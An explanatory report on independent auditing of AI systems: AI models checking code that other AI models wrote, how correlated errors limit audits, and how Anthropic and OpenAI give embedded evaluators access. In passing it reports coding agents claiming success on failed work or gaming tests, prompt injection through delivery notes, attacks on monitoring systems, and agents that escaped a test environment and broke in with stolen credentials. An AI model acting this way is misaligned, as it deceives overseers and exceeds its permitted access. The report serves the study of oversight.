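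Developers also choose to withhold much of the information that outside auditors lack. Davis and colleagues note that auditors of medical devices and ordinary IT systems routinely get full access, even though those industries have trade secrets too. With the source code, the logs and a few days of the engineers' time, an outsider can learn a great deal about a system. Reviewing all this makes the audit more expensive, although using an AI model to help read the code might reduce the cost.

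The objection is therefore a good argument for involving the developer's staff, but a weaker one for letting them reach the verdict. The retailer's engineers knew about the two-second rule but didn't treat it as a flaw until an outsider tested it.

For a more direct test, a third team could plant the same 20 flaws in two copies of one agent, then give one copy to testers from the developer's staff who didn't know about the flaws and the other to outsiders with full access and the same number of days. The totals would show which group found more. The overlap would matter just as much to a buyer, because if both groups found the same ten flaws, paying for the second check would have uncovered no additional ones.

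## Can an AI model audit what an AI model built?

When one AI model builds a program, another can catch flaws that the builder's tests miss, even if both are copies of the same model. The best evidence for this comes from three small programs, and the auditing copy must start without the builder's conversation. It is less clear whether a model from a different company would do better, and two papers from autumn 2026 seem to conflict on this.

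### Why a coding agent's own tests prove little

Several experiments have measured how much it is worth when a coding agent tests its own program and declares it ready.

*FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build software in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. When an agent ended a stage with its own tests passing, the stage passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if it came after a failed stage. The agents' tests were barely informative. Among attempts at the same stage, 52.9% of those that ended with passing self-tests passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that ended with failing self-tests.

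Agents also report success on failed work, and sometimes submit work that their own tests showed was faulty. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 requests that coding agents failed to fulfil. In 184 of them, the agent's last test run passed and the agent reported success. In at least 43, a test that contributed to the failing grade had already appeared in the agent's own test output, and when the agent last mentioned that test, it described it as failing.

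In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), all the agents' tests passed, but the resulting program could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Adding the missing features took about another week. Showing the agent the real tests can cause problems too. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that passed the tests with a throwaway demo and left the requested library unused or unwritten.

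### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier would do better than the builder. They used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment. Each had a specification with ten requirements and a correct reference version. They wrote the first service themselves and had two outside models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, write the others.

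The three services came with 46 planted faults. Each was a small edit to the reference version, after which the service still passed a set of basic tests but failed a more thorough hidden set.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service from its specification and wrote its own tests. A verifier then wrote tests in a new conversation that contained none of the builder's messages. In most conditions the verifier was another copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in one it was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sion and April ran the experiment five times per service. They counted a fault as found if at least one valid test failed on the faulty version. A test was valid only if the correct version passed it.

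| Who wrote the tests | What the tests were based on | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, basic tests and its own code | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
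| Other provider's model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The main comparison was between the builder's tests and the same-model verifier that read the specification before the code. The verifier found 11 of the faults more often than the builder's tests did and one less often. They tied on the other 34. A split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006 after a Holm correction, which accounts for testing two hypotheses).

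The ten-point gap therefore comes from a dozen faults, none of them in the loans service. But the faults follow a clear pattern: the builder had written the code correctly but had not tested it.

One example involves a payment key, which stops a customer from paying twice after a lost connection. The specification tied the key to the user, but a planted fault tied it to the login session, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten chances, while the verifier caught them six times.

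Verifiers that started from the specification also raised at least one question about an ambiguity in 91% of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, and the same-model verifiers that started from the specification raised two of them in most runs. The builder and the verifier that saw the code from the start never raised either. Such questions help the system's owner, who has to decide what the requirement means.

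### The broken harness and the false alarms

After the runs, Sion and April found a defect in their harness, the software that ran all the tests. The harness called every test without arguments, so any test that needed arguments crashed, even on the correct program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid.

The defect made the verifiers look slightly worse than they were. When Sion and April rescored the same tests with the harness fixed, the same-model verifier found faults in 221 of 230 chances, the other provider's verifier in 200 and the builder in 196. The builder had detected the problem during one run, when it left its code unchanged and reported that the verifier's tests were crashing. Using a different model gave no protection against the defect because both providers' verifiers depended on the same harness.

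False alarms were a bigger practical problem. If a company had blocked the release whenever any test failed, the same-model verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, or 8 of 15 with the harness fixed. Only 0.7% of that verifier's tests were themselves wrong, but with 100 tests that each have a 0.7% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong about half the time (1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 0.50). Someone has to read and settle the disputes over such tests. Some of them, for example, required the service to accept passwords made of characters that computers can't encode, a case the specification had left open.

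All 15 of the builder's programs passed the hidden tests, which is the experiment's most important limit. The experiment therefore can't show whether a verifier would stop a faulty release, and it contains no case of one copy of Claude catching another copy's error. Although the planted faults are a good measure of how thorough a set of tests is, they came from the researchers and from other companies' models, so they are a poor measure of whether two copies of a model share the same misunderstanding.

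### Where the worry about shared mistakes comes from

Engineers worried about shared misunderstandings long before AI wrote code. In the 1980s, some safety-critical systems ran several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, and used the answer most versions gave. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program without discussing it, and every version was run on one million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the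 failures had been independent.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis, all of these common faults appeared in programs from more than one university. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. These faults came from the difficulty of the problem, not from the specification. People who have never met make the same mistakes in the harder parts of a problem. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs.

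AI coding agents also seem to make the same mistakes as one another. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

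Different agents often made this mistake in the same way. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. An auditor with the same wrong idea would approve the faulty program.

Redundancy still helped in the study by Ron and colleagues, where letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 models and 224 problems, groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30%.

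### Grading the independence of an AI auditor

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this concern to audits. One of their three scales, described earlier, covers who controls the auditor. The other two cover the components that the auditor shares with the system and how easily someone could tamper with the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
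|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer or the agent itself | The same model, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before they are signed |
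| 3 | Someone other than the developer appoints and pays it | No AI components, and no route for data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The grade for the whole audit is the lowest of the three grades. Suppose the furniture retailer hires an outside laboratory, which uses an AI auditor built on the same model as the refund agent and reads logs from the retailer's supplier. The laboratory gets a 2 for control, a 0 for shared components and a 1 for evidence, so the audit gets a 0.

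This is harsh but not absurd, because the logs would contain the delivery notes that customers wrote, including any hidden instructions, and wording that fooled the refund agent could easily fool an auditor that runs on the same model. If the supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade makes sense if an attacker can choose the weakest point, because secure logs don't help when the auditor can't recognise the flaw recorded in them. However, a 2 on one scale doesn't necessarily give as much protection as a 2 on another. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an in-house team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 outperforms an outside auditor with three 2s, despite its lower overall grade. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They also want a named person, never an AI system, to issue the final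 opinion.

### What a shared blind spot costs

The cost of a shared blind spot depends on how often each auditor misses flaws and how strongly their misses are correlated. Suppose two auditors each miss a flaw with probability *p*. Score each auditor 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss minus *p*². The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the variance:

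*ρ* = [P(both miss) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Rearranging gives the probability that a flaw escapes both:

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each auditor misses 20% of flaws, the results are:

| Correlation between their misses | Flaws that escape both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

If the two auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many flaws escape both auditors as when their misses are independent, because the second auditor misses 60% of the flaws the first missed instead of 20%. At a correlation of 1, the second auditor catches none of the flaws the first missed.

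Hiring more auditors helps less than one might expect. With *n* auditors, the variance of their average score has *n* variance terms and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms, all divided by *n*²:

Variance of the average = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

A group of independent auditors would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the size of the group. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of auditors:

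Effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

At a correlation of 0.5, four auditors count as 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. Even a thousand would count as slightly less than two.

AI models from different families can still make correlated errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the errors of 17 models that interpret images had a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, so changing the family reduced the correlation but left most of it in place.

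The effective number describes an average or a vote, not the chance that every auditor misses a flaw. That chance depends on why their misses are correlated. For example, four auditors might each miss 20% of flaws, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two auditors' misses. If the misses are correlated because some flaws are invisible to all of them, all four will miss about 11% of flaws, and adding auditors will hardly change that. If flaws instead range smoothly from easy to hard to detect, as in a standard statistical model (the beta distribution), all four will miss about 7%, and each new auditor will catch a few more. Tests on pairs of auditors can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to test at least three auditors on the same flaws.

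### The 5.9% figure is an assumption, not a measurement

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find and report only 5.9% of the flaws that the agent missed and that the audit could in principle detect. They did not audit any agents to get this figure.

They assumed that the agent misses 10% of flaws and that 90% of those misses have a cause it shares with an auditor from the same model family. The auditor then catches 9.9% of what the agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what the auditor catches, so the team reports 5.9% of the flaws the agent missed. With other plausible values for the shared causes and the reporting rate, that last figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn readers not to treat any of these figures as expected detection rates for a real system.

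### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Ghanem and Al-Bander expect a model from another company to be a better auditor, because its misses should be less correlated with the builder's. In Sion and April's experiment, however, the verifier from another company did worse than the one that used the same model as the builder. It found 13 faults less often than the same-model verifier did, and it found no fault more often.

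Both could be right, because an auditor's value depends on its skill as well as its independence. Suppose the builder's tests miss 20% of flaws. A same-model verifier that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 12% of flaws undetected. A different model with a correlation of 0.1 could miss 50% on its own and still leave the same 12%. (When the miss rates differ, the last term of the formula becomes *ρ* times the square root of the product of the two variances.)

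Sion and April acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of skill and independence because they compared one model from each company. GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this task. It also used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier, so it may have done less work, although companies count tokens differently. The same-model verifier also missed so few faults that another model could have done only slightly better.

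Other experiments have the same difficulty. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. On code alone, however, a single Claude review had a higher overall score than a GPT-5.4 review. Song also couldn't check the Claude reviews against the model's original output.

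*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes AI attempts to prove an open mathematical result. In three of 12 checks, a verifier based on Google's Gemini approved a proof and a verifier based on OpenAI's GPT rejected it. Adding the GPT verifier prevented three false announcements, but it would also have prevented them on its own, because it never approved a proof.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for using a different model for the audit. It tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and factual questions, so the result depends much less on a single pair of models. Checking helped most when the solver and the verifier came from different model families, and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. None of the tasks involved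 auditing software, though.

Models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google Gemma model and a large Alibaba Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models are wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same company, but also if they are more accurate. Auditing with another company's model may therefore help less as models improve.

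The auditor's sources of information can matter more than its model. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a rule under which an agent's proposed action goes ahead only if two AI checks approve it. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both checks approved:

| | Both checks use the same data source | The second check uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
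| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the model cut the approval rate by about 11 percentage points, while changing the source cut it by about 41. A second source gave little benefit when all the sources were bad. For the retailer, this suggests that getting an AI auditor refund records directly from the payment company should take priority over choosing its model. A fresh context probably helps for a similar reason, because the verifier gets the specification itself rather than the builder's interpretation of it.

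### An experiment that could settle it

To separate skill from independence, each model has to act as both builder and auditor. Suppose models X and Y each build a set of programs and then each audit both sets, with these invented results:

| | Flaws found in X's programs | Flaws found in Y's programs |
|---|---|---|
| X audits | 70% | 85% |
| Y audits | 60% | 45% |

Both models do worse on their own programs, finding an average of 57.5% of the flaws in them and 72.5% of the flaws in the other model's. The 15-point difference is the effect of having a model audit its own work. X's greater skill can't explain it, and neither can a difference in how hard the two sets of flaws are to find, because each model and each set of programs counts equally in both averages. Comparing the models only on X's programs would wrongly suggest that using the same model is better, since X finds 70% of those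 flaws and Y finds 60%.

A company that builds with X might still choose X as its auditor if it could afford only one audit, because X is much better at auditing. If it could afford two, it would need to know which flaws each auditor found as well as how many.

The flaws should be the builders' own mistakes, because planted flaws don't reveal whether a builder and an auditor share a misunderstanding. The tasks therefore have to be hard enough for the builders to fail. The tasks in *FeatureArc* would be hard enough, since nearly half of the stages that the agents considered finished failed the hidden tests. All the auditors should start with a fresh context and have the same tools, information and budget. The researchers would also have to count false alarms.

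Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a related study, in which AI auditors with different degrees of shared components look for faults planted in agents. The study would measure the correlations that they had assumed, and it would include prompt injection, which Sion and April didn't test because they used ordinary web services. Planted faults are easier to count because the researchers know where they all are. Ideally, someone would run both studies.

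Either study would need many different flaws, not just repeated runs of the same few programs. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI code reviewers by running each one three times on each of eight cases. One reviewer found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. The difference was statistically significant if all 24 runs counted as independent (p = 0.017), but not after Kwon grouped the runs by case (p = 0.0625). In the first round, two sets of runs with identical prompts found 15 and 20 defects, so a gap of five can arise without any deliberate change to the reviewer. A study of AI auditors should therefore include repeated audits by the same model to measure how much results differ by chance.

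## How do leading AI companies let outsiders check them?

The largest AI developers choose their outside evaluators, decide what those evaluators can see, and usually keep some control over what the evaluators publish. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI both went further than before by bringing evaluators into their offices. Anthropic gave broader access than OpenAI did, to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. But three weeks after announcing this access, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from a METR report about the company.

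No law required either arrangement. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice also asks for outside evaluation, with the exemptions described earlier.

### Security audits and tests of model behaviour

As under the EU's Code of Practice, company security and model behaviour need separate checks by different experts:

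| | Company security | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Could a thief or a bribed employee copy the weights? | Does the model deceive its users or help with an attack? |
| Who implements the controls | Security and IT staff | The researchers who train the model and build its safeguards |
| Who tests from outside | Penetration testers, who try to break in, and certification auditors | Specialist evaluators and government institutes |
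| Main evidence | Access records, system settings, attempted break-ins | The model's answers, its written reasoning, training records |
| Who publishes | Usually the company, which shows customers a certificate or report | The company, in the "system card" it issues with a new model; sometimes the evaluator too |

In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises show whether the company would notice an agent misbehaving on its own network, but provide much less evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

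Most of the evaluations that AI companies publicise test behaviour, so a customer who reads that a company has been "independently evaluated" should ask which kind of evaluation it was.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper whose categories of access appeared earlier, proposes that auditors examine both. Its four areas of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It also recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including how managers make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it never goes on sale.

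The paper grades audits by how much a reader can rely on them. It calls the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor examines | How far it relies on the company's word | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavily | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, using more non-public information | Less | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
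| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Less still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, thoroughly enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not for anything significant | Not yet feasible |

An auditor's access should be proportional to the confidence the audit is supposed to give. That access can include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff.

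The paper counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI among the first AAL-1 audits. METR used public evidence and three kinds of private evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic supplied all of the private evidence, and METR could not easily have discovered a document that nobody mentioned.

AAL-4 is so difficult for the same reason. The retailer's auditor could find the fifteenth tool by comparing a list with the logs, but an auditor at an AI company might have to show that there was no secret training run. That could require accounting for all of the company's computing power, including any it rents.

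Most evaluations at the end of 2025 did not reach even AAL-1. According to the paper, most evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying customer and worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Each evaluation covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. System cards sometimes left out how the outsiders had tested the model, or even who they were. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's models. A competitor knows what to look for, but this approach is limited because neither company would want to show its rival how it trains a model.

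To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that:

- auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit
- standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor
- people who move between auditing and the industry, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period
- researchers urgently look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company under audit.

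The last point matters more in AI than in most industries, because an auditor that specialises in the most advanced AI has only a few possible clients. The paper blames accounting scandals such as Enron partly on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

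Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would benefit from its advice, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI later chose all three as assessors. This is a reason to look for support from elsewhere, though the advice may still be right, and these are the people who know most about how such evaluations go in practice. The Gujarat trial provides some independent evidence of the dangers of letting clients choose their auditors.

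### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators who would verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had started. The aim is to bring evaluators' understanding of the company's systems closer to the company's own.

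Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms quoted in a Ukrainian news story, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

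METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These are good terms for an evaluator, but METR had much less generous ones for the report it published on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential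 details from speeding up rival developers.

METR handled the redactions about as well as it could, opening the report with a summary of them and including a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, and another evaluator can check that interpretation only if Anthropic shares the same evidence.

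An earlier review suggests a partial remedy. In March, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the company's decisions about what to remove. The public couldn't read the missing passages but could learn what an outsider who had read them thought of the cuts.

#### Money and independence

One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company. METR doesn't seem to depend on AI companies for its income. AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens to run them, but it also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. If METR fell out with Anthropic, it would mainly lose access, which would be a serious loss because its work depends on seeing unreleased models.

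Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less clearly independent. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Accenture will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. It also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

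#### Is METR a real check?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, for three reasons. It has too few staff. Some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. And Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

The third objection seems the strongest. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, and Gyges is probably right that many of them would disqualify a financial auditor. But METR told its readers prominently that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, which an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have done.

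The arrangement is also not a security audit. METR's published reviews of Anthropic have mostly dealt with sabotage, misalignment and automated research. Six people with employee-like access might well notice careless handling of the model's weights, but finding out whether professional thieves could steal the weights requires other specialists.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Their assignments are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

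| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including any that OpenAI missed | Saved copies of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI's general rules for assessors, which include disclosure periods |
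| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | A report with redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its researchers analyse the models' internals with its own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings will be public |

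All of these checks concern model behaviour and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they won't show whether an outsider could steal the model weights.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

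The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a significant restriction, because a company's newest model may be its riskiest and staff may already be using it for important work. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's management will see them. But the findings won't reach the public or other companies that might be about to make the same mistake.

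*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is normal for security flaws, because attackers can use a published method of evading a monitor until someone repairs the monitor. It is harder to justify a delay for a finding that attackers can't exploit, such as that an internal test measures the wrong thing.

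#### Talking to employees

Apollo Research agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

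Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can report the gap if it appears in the logs, but if nobody kept the logs, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm it. This requirement has some merit because the engineer may be mistaken. But the retailer's auditor could look in the code for the two-second rule after an engineer mentioned it, while an assessor with a narrower scope may hear about a problem and have no way to confirm it.

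OpenAI also keeps a list of employees whom assessors may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

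Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems fair. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. An organisation in that position is close to being a second builder. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

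The assessors have gained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether an assessor had found nothing or hadn't been allowed to look.

### Three dismissals and a dispute about who may speak

OpenAI's rules on conversations are especially sensitive because a few weeks earlier, in July 2026, a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

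By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) was covering the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later both sides had given their accounts, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports:

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
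| Reason for the dismissals | An investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" | Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests |
| Contact with outsiders | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and says that talking to METR was his job |
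| Care with information | The company needs "a high degree of trust" | Their letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material |

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't specified which information the three mishandled, and Korbak says he wasn't given more details either. Both accounts could be true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules don't allow.

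The uncertainty may matter more to other employees than the answer. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs and doesn't know what is allowed may tell an assessor nothing beyond what the documents already show, and no clause in the assessor's contract can fully make up for that.

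The list of approved employees could help by giving the people on it written permission to speak, which Korbak apparently didn't have. It wouldn't help an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed something wrong, because the company will learn of the conversation before it leads to anything. Anthropic's general encouragement to share is better for that employee, as long as the company doesn't later punish someone for sharing too much.

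### Government testers

In a third arrangement, government institutes test models before release. The UK has the AI Security Institute and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the UK and US AI Safety Institutes. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed both, under their older names, among the outside testers of its o3 model, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. These testers received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch.

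These institutes examine the model's behaviour, particularly whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions collaborations in which government testers also saw internal documents and models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Such testing is still very different from a security inspection of the company's offices and computers.

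Government institutes don't need the company's money, and they can consult colleagues who know classified details about weapons and foreign hackers. But companies take part voluntarily, so the institutes can't demand access to a model or make the developer wait for their results. In this respect they have less power than an EU notified body, which can refuse a certificate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing, rather than having governments do all the auditing. The government would set minimum standards for competence and independence, and punish negligent auditors. The paper argues that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep pace with new models, and that government-only auditing would give one institution too much control over AI.

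The argument about expertise is reasonable, but private evaluators are short of experts too. Supervision would help only if the supervisor could see the evidence the auditor saw. For example, a public body that could read METR's unredacted evidence about Anthropic could judge whether METR had interpreted it sensibly, without publishing any of it.

### Do secrets justify the limits?

The companies have good reasons to keep some things private. Anthropic points out that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that information about its computing power and training is commercially sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* agrees that many details should stay confidential, and argues that this is a reason to use auditors, who can read material the public can't.

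Evaluators can also leak confidential information. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for accessing public AI models, and later probed its computer systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. As part of its strict precautions, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. But an evaluator that works with several competing developers is still an attractive target, and each person who learns a secret adds some risk.

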